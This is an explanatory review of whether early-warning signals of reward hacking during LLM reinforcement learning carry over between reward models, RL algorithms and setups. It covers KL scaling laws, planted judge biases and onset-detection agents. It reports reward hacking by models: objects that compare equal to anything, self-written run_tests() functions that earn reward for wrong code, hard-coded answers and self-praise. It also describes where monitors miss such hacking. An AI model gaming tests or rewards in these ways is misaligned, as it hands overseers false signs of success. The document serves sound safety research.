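# Do early-warning signals of reward hacking carry over between reward models and RL algorithms?

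## What the signals should warn of, and what carrying over would mean

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by scoring its outputs and updating it to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of large language models use RL late in training to make answers more helpful and to improve results in mathematics and programming. The score is called the reward. Experts can't read millions of responses, so training almost always maximises a proxy reward, a more practical stand-in for the quality the designer wants. That quality is the true reward, which experimenters approximate with a stronger reward model, an unbiased judge or a complete test suite (many papers call this the "gold" reward).

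Proxy and true reward usually rise together at first. Over-optimisation is the stage of training in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. Reward hacking is a behaviour in which the model earns a high proxy reward without doing the intended task. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) give a simple example in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. Their model, asked to sort a list, returned an object programmed to count as equal to anything, and the tests accepted it.

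An early-warning signal is a quantity, measured before or during training, that researchers claim changes before reward hacking starts. Such a signal is most useful when developers can't easily measure the true reward, since otherwise they could track that instead. But researchers can only check a signal where they have the true reward or something close to it. So nearly every practical use of a signal depends on it carrying over to a setup where nobody has checked it.

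### Where the proxy reward comes from

To build a reward model, developers ask people which response in a pair they prefer and train a network to predict their choices. The network then gives any new response a single score. An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that scores a response, usually against written criteria. A verifiable reward comes from a program, such as unit tests for code or an answer check for mathematics. The usual abbreviations are RLHF (RL from human feedback), RLAIF (RL from AI feedback) and RLVR (RL with verifiable rewards).

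The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats reward models, judges and verifiers as lossy summaries of what people want. A reward model reduces many people's preferences to one number, so a confident tone or tidy formatting can earn a high score. A judge passes its own blind spots on to the model it scores. A verifier checks the final answer but not how the model reached it. Checks run by a program can be hacked too. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models on programming problems whose prompts mentioned an evaluation function called run_tests() without showing it. A model could write its own run_tests() and collect full reward for wrong code.

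These sources also go wrong at different times. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that a reward model has to extrapolate as the policy (the model in training) moves into text unlike the comparison data. A flaw in a test harness, by contrast, is fully present from the first step, and training changes only how often the policy finds it. There is no obvious reason why one signal should track both processes.

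### The algorithms and the advantage

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples responses from the policy, scores them and adjusts their probabilities. Clipping stops the update from pushing the probability of a token (a word or word fragment) further once it has moved far enough in the wanted direction. PPO also trains a second network, the value function, which predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. This prediction is the baseline, and the advantage is the actual outcome minus this baseline. Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a positive advantage makes the sampled text more likely and a negative one less likely.

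Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the value function. It samples a group of G responses to the same prompt and takes the group's own average as the baseline. If response i has reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. In this basic form every token of the response gets the same advantage, whereas PPO gives each token its own.

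Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no RL loop. It trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) presents it as implicitly optimising the same objective as RLHF, without an explicit reward model. Best-of-n sampling does not change the model's weights. The model generates n responses, and the one with the highest proxy reward is selected. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that over-optimisation occurs there too, because a larger n selects more strongly for the same imperfect score.

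The choice of baseline affects any warning signal based on advantages. Suppose GRPO samples a group of eight responses to a coding problem, where one hacks the tests and gets a reward of 1 while seven honest attempts fail and get 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the hack's advantage is about +2.65 and each failure's is about −0.38. If half the group hacks, each hack's advantage is +1. If all eight hack, every advantage is zero, and the reward on that prompt no longer changes the policy. In PPO, if the value function correctly predicts 0.125 at the start of the response, the single hack's advantage there is 0.875 before any rescaling. A threshold on the size of advantages therefore has no fixed meaning across GRPO and PPO, and it can't be applied to DPO or best-of-n, which don't compute such advantages.

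Something similar holds for the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained policy's output distribution has moved from the starting model's. Trainers estimate it by sampling responses from the policy and averaging the difference between the log-probabilities that the two models assign to them. In its standard form, PPO subtracts a KL penalty from the reward, and GRPO includes one in the loss function. Lambert reports that many RLVR codebases have switched the penalty off. The same KL divergence can therefore come from a run with a KL penalty or from one without it.

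### The candidate signals, and three claims about them

Researchers have proposed roughly these:

- The proxy reward rises while an independent measure of quality stays flat.
- Responses grow longer without getting better.
- The KL divergence from the starting model passes some level.
- The advantages used in the update take on an unusual pattern.
- Activations, the numbers inside a network as it processes text, shift in the reward model or in the policy.
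- The starting model already hacks at some rate before RL begins, which might foretell how soon hacking takes over.

A paper can make three claims about a signal on this list, and papers often conflate them. The weakest is that the signal accompanies hacking. This is easy to show but of little use on its own, because any two quantities that rise during training will correlate. A stronger claim is that the signal precedes hacking, which requires a rule for when the alarm sounds and evidence that it sounds before the hacking starts. The strongest claim, and the one a developer needs, is that the signal precedes hacking in a new setup with the threshold unchanged, and only this counts as carrying over without qualification.

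Beigi and colleagues' main timing result supports precedence but not carrying over. They questioned each saved version of their model about a fixed set of hacks and scored how often it recognised them as hacks. On curves averaged over runs, the score crosses 0.35 near step 124, and sustained hacking begins near step 164. They call 0.35 a descriptive threshold and find the same order of events at nearby values. This makes the finding more credible for their experiment, but it gives a developer with a different model and test harness no reason to use 0.35 as the threshold.

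A signal might carry over only partly, always rising before hacking does but needing a new threshold in each setup. That would be useful to know, but a team can set the new threshold only with runs from the new setup in which it has already identified hacking, and by then much of the early warning has come too late.

### Onset comes before lead time

A detector is a signal together with a rule, usually a threshold, for raising an alarm. Its lead time is the number of training steps between the alarm and onset, the step at which hacking or over-optimisation begins. Each study sets its own rule for onset. Deng and colleagues use the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses show hacking. Beigi and colleagues require a hack rate of 25% or more at two evaluations in a row. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang,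 Hao and colleagues (2026) plant a known bias in an LLM judge and require both a gap between biased and clean reward and a visible shortcut among the top-scoring responses.

The choice of onset rule can determine whether an alarm counts as early or late. In the experiment of Beigi and colleagues, the share of full-suite tests passed peaks at 0.49 near step 100 and then collapses to 0.12, while the proxy reward climbs to 0.86. The alarm at step 124 is 40 steps early if onset is when the hack rate crosses its threshold, but about 24 steps late if onset is the peak of the true reward. The rules disagree because a program counts as a hack only if it scores at least 0.8 on the proxy tests and below 0.1 on the full suite. Between the two onsets, programs that satisfied the proxy but only part of the full suite became common, and these were not counted as hacks. Either rule is defensible, depending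 on whether a team wants the best model from the run (step 100) or mainly fears outright cheating (step 164).

Some papers study warnings that come earlier within a single response, not earlier in training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), hacking onset is a code edit that a judge labels a hack, and the candidate predictor is an internal measurement over the last 128 reasoning tokens before the model acts. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports that signs of hacking often appear earlier in a model's activations than in its final output. Such a warning might let someone stop a response, but it is not evidence that a signal would appear training steps before hacking does.

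Onset also depends partly on chance. Deng and colleagues found that repeated runs of one recipe reach onset at different steps, and that a higher initial hack rate does not reliably bring an earlier onset. A lead time from one run is therefore only one sample. Runs that never hack also need an assigned onset step, and Deng and colleagues use the last step of the run. This is reasonable for forecasting, but a lead time computed that way would grow with the length of the schedule.

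### What can change between setups

A setup is one combination of reward source, RL algorithm, policy model and task. A signal might fail to carry over when any of these four changes, or when the type of exploit changes. The exploit can change even within the same setup, for instance when a developer patches one loophole and the policy finds another. Wang, Tian and colleagues sort exploits into four levels: surface features such as length and flattery; shortcuts in reasoning, such as a fabricated derivation; manipulation of the evaluator's weaknesses; and tampering with the environment, such as rewriting tests. Response length is an obvious signal for padding, but it is unlikely to catch hard-coded answers, which can be short. One hack that Deng and colleagues print is a function that returns 0 when its input is 1 and otherwise returns the input unchanged.

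Studies seldom vary the reward model or the RL algorithm alone. Pan and colleagues warn that the choice of RL algorithm, the data and the quality of value estimation all confound the measured effect of a reward. Their chart of the field pairs PPO with human and AI feedback and GRPO with verifiable rewards, so a typical PPO paper and a typical GRPO paper also differ in reward source, and probably in task. These pairings are only customary, since *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, ran it against a trained reward model, and Wang, Hao and colleagues ran it against an LLM judge.

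Deng and colleagues test generality by varying model size, prompt order, the number of responses per prompt and the learning rate. This covers a broad range of training recipes, but every run uses GRPO on programming problems with program-checked rewards, so the results don't show what happens with PPO or a reward model.

### Counting alarms

Three rates describe a detector's performance. Recall is the share of hacking runs in which it raises an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean runs in which it does. Precision is the share of alarms that come from hacking runs, so it also depends on how many runs of each kind there are.

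Suppose a team applies a detector with 80% recall and a 20% false-alarm rate to 20 training runs.

| | 5 of 20 runs hack | 10 of 20 runs hack |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 4 | 8 |
| Missed hacking runs | 1 | 2 |
| False alarms | 3 | 2 |
| Precision | 57% | 80% |

The columns use the same detector. Precision is 23 points higher in one of them only because hacking is more common there. Such differences in how often hacking occurs are to be expected, since Wang, Hao and colleagues saw hacking emerge in six of their eight judge experiments and never in the other two.

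Comparing only precision can also hide a failure to carry over. If the false-alarm rate in the second setup had tripled to 60%, the detector would give 8 true and 6 false alarms, and precision would be 57%, the same as in the first setup. A paper that reported only precision would make the detector appear to carry over perfectly. A comparison between setups should use recall and the false-alarm rate, and give the number of runs, because with five hacking runs a single miss lowers recall by 20 percentage points.

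Run length also distorts the comparison. A detector that checks its signal 100 times in a run, with a 1% chance of a false alarm at each check, will raise at least one false alarm in 63% of clean runs if the checks are independent. Real checks are correlated, so the figure will usually be lower, but a threshold tuned on short runs will still tend to raise more false alarms on long ones. Lead time should also be reported with the false-alarm rate, because an alarm that sounds at step 1 of every run has the longest possible lead time and perfect recall, but a false-alarm rate of 100%.

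## Theory and fitted curves: distance from the starting model as a warning

The KL divergence from the starting model has more theory behind it than any other candidate signal. The idea is that a reward model becomes less reliable the further the policy moves from where it started. If quality began to fall at about the same distance in every setup, a developer could stop each run there without measuring the true reward.

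### Measuring the rise and fall

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how quality changes with this distance. Human ratings would have cost too much at the scale needed, so they replaced human judgement with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the response with the higher gold score as the preferred one, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, with either PPO or best-of-n, and scored the results with the gold model.

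For best-of-n the KL divergence follows from n alone: it is log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. That gives 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the gold reward gained over the starting model. Two formulas then fit the data:

- Best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)
- RL: R = d(a − b log d)

The constant a governs the early climb, and b governs how strongly further distance offsets that climb. Each method has its own a and b. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying several on their data, so the best evidence for them is that the best-of-n formula, chosen using data up to n = 1,000, then held up to n = 60,000. The RL formula can't be right very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

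As the proxy reward model grew, b changed smoothly, and for RL a single value of a worked for every size. This let the researchers predict the peak for different sizes within their family of reward models. More comparison data also raised the gold reward, but a and b did not follow as clear a trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did barely better than chance.

### Where the peak lies

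The peak is where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), a KL divergence of a²/(4b²). For RL the slope is a − b log d − b. Setting it to zero gives log d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), a KL divergence of exp(2a/b − 2). (One figure caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum best-of-n score, but by the formula it is the distance at which the maximum occurs. The score there is a²/(4b).)

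In the RL case, the peak's location depends exponentially on a/b, so modest changes in b move it a long way. Here are the peaks for invented coefficients, with a = 1 throughout.

| | b = 0.25 | b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| RL: KL at the peak | 403 | 7.4 |
| RL: gold reward at the peak | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| Best-of-n: KL at the peak | 4 | 1 |
| Best-of-n: gold reward at the peak | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Suppose a team finds the limit of 403 in an RL run with the first reward model and keeps it for the second. Under the formula, the second run ends with a gold reward of about −10, far worse than the starting model. If the team instead uses the second reward model's limit of 7.4 for the first, the run stops at a gold reward of 2.0 when it could have reached 5.0.

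A KL limit chosen for one method also may not suit another. Gao and colleagues found that RL needs far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it. Best-of-n only selects among the starting model's responses, whereas each RL step starts from the policy that the last step produced. They conclude that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, although RL still peaked at a higher gold reward.

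A team might instead fit a and b on the early part of its own run and compute the peak in advance. Gao and colleagues tested formulas fitted at low KL on higher KL, and report that they predicted well. However, small errors in a/b move the computed peak a lot. If the true ratio is 4, an estimate 10% too low puts the RL peak at a KL of 181 instead of 403, and one 10% too high puts it at 898. The curve is fairly flat near its top, so stopping at either point would lose only about a tenth of the achievable gain. The bigger obstacle is that the fit needs measurements of the true reward during the run, and a team that has those gains only some lead time from the formula.

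### KL penalties, policy size and the passage of time

KL did carry over across two changes in these experiments, one of which was a change in the KL penalty. Runs with and without a penalty had about the same gold reward at any given KL, so the penalty acted like early stopping. But the penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. Changing the penalty would therefore require a new threshold for an alarm based on the proxy reward, but not for one based on KL. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

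The other change was the size of the policy. The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold. This is encouraging for a team that moves to a larger policy and keeps the reward model, but the evidence covers only two policy sizes.

Even in that favourable case, KL is a poor detector because it rises in healthy runs too. Without a penalty, it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. A KL threshold then amounts to a limit on training time, because every run that lasts long enough will cross it. Gao and colleagues also point out that a policy can drift in ways that change neither reward, and that a small, targeted change can alter behaviour substantially at low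 KL.

### DPO and related methods

DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, yet quality still rises and then falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO with IPO and SLiC, which also train on preference pairs. IPO uses a squared loss to target a fixed margin between the preferred and the rejected response, and SLiC uses a loss that stops widening the margin once it is large enough. The researchers trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven strengths of KL constraint. They measured true reward by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

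With all three methods, loosening the constraint first raised this win rate and then lowered it. The 6.9-billion-parameter models with loose constraints did best after about 25% of one pass through the data, then got worse as KL kept rising. IPO was the least prone to this decline, and penalising length did not remove it. The training loss and the model's accuracy at ranking preference pairs had little relation to the win rate, so neither would have given a warning.

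Policy size mattered much more here than in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. The smallest model moved furthest from its starting point and got worse almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. The two findings are compatible because the policy in DPO is also the reward model, so a larger policy means a larger reward model, and Gao and colleagues also found that larger reward models withstand more optimisation.

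Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the many different policies that fit the preference data equally well. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain one comparison in which A beats B and one in which B beats A. The DPO loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally likely, even if the policy gives nearly all of its probability to C, which nobody has rated. Real preference data cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so training can shift probability to unrated text without raising the loss.

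The RL formula of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, did about as well, so the data don't show which of the two formulas is better. The choice matters for forecasting because formulas that agree up to the last measurement can give quite different distances for a later peak.

### Newer fits

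Similar curves appear in other studies. *RePO* (2025), which introduces a preference-training method without a reference model, applies the same RL formula but measures distance as the average margin by which the model favours preferred responses over rejected ones. The survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues calls the pattern remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes. That is a fair description of the shape, but each study fits its own constants, and the location of the peak depends on them. The shared shape therefore gives a developer good reason to expect a peak in a new run, but very little information about where it will be.

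Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, try to tie the peak to something a developer knows in advance, the number of human comparisons behind the reward model. In their theoretical model the gain in true reward cannot exceed

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL limit, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of the true reward and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. While K is smaller than the logarithm, allowing more distance can still improve quality. Once K exceeds the logarithm, there is too little information in the comparisons to support further gains, and extra distance risks over-optimisation. The KL limit should therefore grow with the logarithm of M. If it grew one for one with that logarithm, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by about 6.2. This shows how the limit grows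 but not what it should be, because p is a simplification that a team can't measure from its data.

Aouad and colleagues repeat the design of Gao and colleagues with current models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplies the gold labels, and the proxies are Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. With clean labels, a formula in which the peak gain grows with √(log M) accounts for 97% to 99% of the variation. For the smallest proxy, a plain log M does nearly as well. These fits concern the height of the peak, so the advice on where to set the KL limit rests mainly on the theory. Aouad and colleagues also trained no policies, which they leave to future work. They used best-of-n and a mathematical reweighting of sampled responses that approximates the ideal result of RL with a KL penalty.

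*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about soft best-of-n, which favours high-scoring responses without always taking the top one. If the reward model is perfect, always taking the top response is best. If it has errors, the best setting favours high scores less strongly, by an amount that depends on the size of the errors.

### When reward errors have heavy tails

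The fitted curves all have KL growing before quality falls. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the proxy reward can come apart from quality with almost no KL at all. They treat the proxy reward as the sum of true quality and an error. The result depends on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows, and light-tailed otherwise. If the errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, the argument runs as follows:

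1. Pick a very high reward t, and let q be the tiny share of the starting model's responses that score above it.
2. Construct a new policy that raises the total probability of these responses from q to c/t, where c is the gain in reward we want. Their probabilities relative to one another stay the same, and all other responses become slightly less likely.
3. The average proxy reward rises by at least about c, because a share c/t of responses now scores more than t.
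4. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · log((c/t)/q). With a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so this product shrinks towards zero as t increases.

Since c can be any number, a policy can reach any given proxy reward with a KL arbitrarily close to zero. If true quality is light-tailed, such a small KL allows only a small change in its average. The argument applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text, and a policy that writes token by token can reproduce the required probabilities exactly.

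For example, if c = 10 and t = 10,000, one response in a thousand is extreme. With a heavy tail, where the chance of exceeding t falls as 1/t³, the KL is about 0.02. With a light tail, where that chance falls as e^(−t), the same construction gives a KL of about 10. A KL alarm would not go off in the heavy-tailed case, even though the proxy reward rose sharply.

The theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training with a fixed penalty is more likely to increase both reward and KL. They worry more about trainers that adjust the penalty to hold KL at a target. Under such a trainer, the policy can still raise its reward by making rare hacks more extreme and offset the extra KL by letting ordinary responses get worse.

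They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, but the rewards mostly looked light-tailed. Scores for ordinary text from a chat model were close to a normal distribution, while scores for random tokens were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring nonsense found nothing that a policy could usefully exploit. A policy that produced the best example 1% of the time would have a KL of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 in reward. The search covered only a small part of the possible texts, and the tail of the reward is indirect evidence about the tail of the error.

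Light-tailed errors alone don't explain why quality falls. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper bound, then weakening the KL penalty makes quality grow without limit. Gao and colleagues had derived a simpler version, in which normally distributed noise slows the growth of true reward but never reverses it. The curves Gao and colleagues measured do turn down, so either the errors depend on quality or the errors' distribution breaks the assumptions of these proofs. Kwa and colleagues think dependence is more likely, because responses with large errors may have features people dislike, but they allow that the reward models Gao and colleagues used may have had heavy-tailed errors. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to how the reward model behaves on unfamiliar text. On any of these accounts, the location of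 the peak depends on the particular reward model's mistakes.

A heavy-tailed reward isn't a reliable warning either. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that best-of-n can keep improving under a heavy-tailed reward if correct responses dominate the extreme scores.

### GRPO and verifiable rewards

A test harness that returns only 0 or 1 has no extreme scores, so the heavy-tail theorem doesn't apply to it. Hacking is still possible, and *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which policy updates favour hacked responses over correct ones that earn the same reward.

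If the starting model hacks a problem with probability p, and training makes it always hack without changing the relative probabilities of the different hacks, the KL divergence on that problem is log(1/p). This is 4.6 if the model hacked 1% of the time at first and 9.2 if it hacked once in 10,000 attempts, so the threshold would have to change with the initial hack rate. A model that goes from solving the problem honestly 1% of the time to always solving it honestly also ends at 4.6, so KL cannot distinguish it from the model that went from hacking 1% of the time to always hacking.

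The evidence for GRPO is mostly about the shape of the curve. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports the same qualitative rise and fall in legal reasoning, where the decline comes partly from the policy switching to a different kind of output. Gao and colleagues had warned that abrupt changes in more capable models might break their fitted trends. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) parallels their result on policy size. With a weak LLM judge on medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that the policy had not met rose by about 25 percentage points at each policy size tested (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters).

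*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) fits curves to RL on mathematics problems for models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The curves relate performance to training resources by a power law, so they can help a team plan compute but don't show where proxy and true reward diverge.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Gandhudi, 2026) predicts failures from the verifier instead of from distance from the starting model. Gandhudi degraded an exact verifier in seven ways and trained policies against each version. An audit of the verifier's errors and a short pilot measuring how often the reward reached its maximum together predicted which type of failure a run would produce. The audit needs no policy model, and its result stayed the same across nine configurations that varied the training framework, the model vendor and other settings.

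## Experiments with a known true reward: rising reward and flat quality

The gap between the proxy reward and a second estimate of quality that is not used in training is a more direct signal than the KL divergence. By the time a team sees rising reward and flat quality, over-optimisation is already under way. The gap can give an earlier warning because it widens as soon as quality rises more slowly than the proxy. But this also happens in runs that are still improving, so someone has to decide how wide a gap justifies an alarm. The gap also stays small, however badly the policy behaves, if the quality estimate shares the proxy's errors. A team with an estimate that is both accurate and easy to obtain would do better to train on it.

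### A judge with a planted bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues avoid the second difficulty by starting from a reward they treat as true and adding a known error. Their test environment, CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL), uses two LLM judges. One scores each response against a rubric, a list of written criteria. The other only checks whether the response has some feature that should not matter. The policy then trains on

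proxy reward = clean score + α · b

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and α is the size of the bonus, 0.5 in the main experiments. The clean score runs from 0 to 1 and stands in for the true reward. When two of the researchers rated a sample of responses themselves, their ratings differed from it by 0.095 on average.

The researchers trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, with GRPO on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. They planted one of four biases in each run. The biases rewarded certain words or stock phrases such as "feel free" (lexical), warm closing remarks (tone), claims that the answer was good (self-praise), or a fixed layout (format). Hacking emerged in six of the eight settings, all except tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, where the researchers suspect the feature was too rare for the policy to come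 across it in time.

To date the onset, they track the average gap between proxy and clean score and the share of top-scoring responses (proxy reward of at least 0.99) that contain the shortcut. They combine three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with four for the share (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). Each of the 12 pairs gives a candidate onset, which is the first step at which both quantities, after light smoothing, reach their thresholds. The most frequent candidate becomes the reference onset, and the earliest and latest bound an interval.

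| Dataset and bias | Reference onset (step) | Interval | Odds ratio, first 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

In the VerInstruct format run, an alarm at step 290 would come 11 steps before the earliest candidate onset and 153 steps before the latest. In the HealthBench lexical run, the choice of thresholds moves the onset by only 4 steps. The format shortcut spread slowly, probably because it is hard for a small model to produce. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the format in 66% of attempts and the others in at least 95%.

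The proxy is the clean score plus the bonus, so the gap between the proxy and the clean score is 0.5 times the share of responses that earn the bonus. The three thresholds therefore correspond to 16%, 20% and 24% of responses. This means the onset rule marks when the shortcut becomes common, whether or not quality has stopped rising. Because the gap helps to define onset, these runs can't show that the gap comes before onset.

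Counting how many top-scoring responses use the shortcut can give earlier warning. In the VerInstruct format run, this share, smoothed over a longer period, reached 20% at step 171, 130 steps before the reference onset. In the HealthBench lexical run, it reached 20% only at step 93, two steps after onset. The shortcut is overrepresented in the top-scoring group because a response that uses it needs a clean score of only 0.49 to get in, compared with 0.99 for one without it. This makes the shortcut easier to detect there, but counting it requires already knowing what it is.

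On HealthBench, the damage was also hard to see without a clean run for comparison. The starting model scored 42.8, and a model trained without a planted bias scored 47.4. The three hacking runs ended at 44.4 (lexical), 43.2 (tone) and 36.1 (self-praise). Two of them finished above the starting model, so a developer who only compared scores before and after training would have concluded that it had worked. But on the instruction-following benchmark, all three hacking runs on VerInstruct finished below the starting model.

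### Which biases the policy finds first

The onsets range from step 68 to step 478, and Wang, Hao and colleagues explain the spread by how often each feature accompanies good answers early in training. They call a response successful if its clean score is above 0.5. The odds ratio in the table divides the odds that a successful response has the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one has it. If 20% of successful responses and 10% of unsuccessful ones contained self-praise, the ratio would be 0.25/0.11, or about 2.25. A feature with a ratio above 1 is more common in good answers than in bad ones, so training that reinforces good answers reinforces the feature too. If the ratio is below 1, the feature is more common in bad answers, and training towards quality discourages it.

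In these runs, features with lower ratios had later onsets. Self-praise had the lowest ratio and the latest onset on both datasets. If the relation were reliable, the ratio could be used to forecast onset, since it is available at step 60, before any of the onsets. Someone would still need to suspect the right feature and have clean scores for the early responses.

The evidence for the relation is weaker than the table suggests. The researchers repeated the HealthBench lexical and VerInstruct format runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, and report that the relation holds at every bonus size. Their figures for these two runs don't support this. The lexical hack always began at least 180 steps before the format hack, so it should have the higher ratio. It does at a bonus of 0.5 (0.91 against 0.86), but not at 0.3 (0.79 against 0.88) or 1.0 (0.87 against 0.95). If the ratio covers the first 30 steps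 instead of 60, the order is wrong at all three bonus sizes. The relation may hold only within a dataset, where the ratios in the table follow the order of the onsets, but each dataset has only three hacking runs, and three runs fall into the right order by chance one time in six. The researchers also give no ratios for the two settings in which hacking never emerged, though these would have been a useful test.

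When hacking starts also depends on the size of the bonus. In the HealthBench lexical run, it started at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5, and step 70 with 1.0. A developer doesn't know how large a judge's hidden biases are, so even a correct ranking of features would not be enough to predict when hacking will start.

### Finding the onset in the training log

Wang, Hao and colleagues also built an LLM agent that looks for the onset of reward hacking without access to the clean score. It receives the prompts, responses, proxy rewards and rubrics from the training log and can run its own code on them. The agent compares early responses with late ones, proposes a shortcut, counts how often that shortcut occurs at different training steps, and narrows down when its frequency began to rise sharply.

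With the better of two underlying models, the agent's onset estimates were off by a total of 120 steps across the six hacking runs. Four of the estimates were within 7 steps of the reference onset. The VerInstruct format run accounts for 82 of the 120 steps, though its estimate, step 383, still lies inside the reference interval. General-purpose coding agents with the same files were off by 198 to 420 steps in total.

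Two simpler monitors did much worse. They examined 16 evenly spaced training steps, three responses at a time, and judged each step separately. Unlike the agent, they could read the policy's reasoning as well as its answers. Both missed all three HealthBench runs. On the other three, the errors came to 217 steps for the monitor without the proxy reward and 300 for the one with it. The researchers argue that such monitors cannot compare answers over time. A friendly closing sentence looks harmless in a single answer and becomes suspicious only when nearly every answer has one and earlier answers did not.

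That comparison over time also means that the agent's result is not advance warning. The researchers describe the test as offline and retrospective, although they also say that the agent ran alongside training. Its method relies on late checkpoints, and the logs extended far beyond the onset. One trial version of the agent dated the VerInstruct lexical hack to step 631, the last step in the log, when the reference onset was step 116. In the HealthBench self-praise run, the final agent chose step 454 for an onset at step 460, but it had the later responses available, so this doesn't mean that anyone would have had six steps' notice.

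Measuring lead time would require revealing the log to the agent one step at a time and recording when it first raised an alarm. The test would also need runs without hacking. The researchers had these, from the two settings in which hacking did not emerge and from the runs without a planted bias, but they tested the agent only on the six hacking runs. Its recall on those runs was perfect, but its false-alarm rate is unknown. The results do show that a log without any independent quality score contains enough information to date these hacks afterwards, for about five US cents per run.

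### Held-out reward models

Outside such experiments, developers have no true reward to measure and need a substitute, such as a second reward model that the policy never trains against. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) describes an early use of this idea by Bai and colleagues in 2022, who split their preference data in two and trained a reward model on each half. They used one model to train the policy and the other to evaluate it. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point.

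Eisenstein and colleagues found that a gap of this kind understates the problem when the two reward models are fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. This gave 25 reward models per task and size, with nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test comparisons. They then used one reward model to select the best of n responses and scored the selected responses with the others. Reward models from a different pretraining run gave these responses clearly lower scores than reward models from the same run as the selecting model. The difference persisted up to the largest size, 3 billion parameters.

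The preference data also matter. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) scored best-of-n picks with two reward models, one trained on the same collection of preferences as the models that made the picks and the other on preferences released alongside the test prompts. Picks by standard reward models did well on the first score and worse on the second, so a team with only the first would have had a more favourable picture. For the baseline methods, the second score fell once the KL divergence passed 3, which corresponds to choosing from about 54 responses.

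### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of reward models that score the same response. If their scores differ, at least some of them must be wrong. Growing differences, which can be measured without the true reward, might therefore be a sign that the policy has started producing text on which the scores are unreliable.

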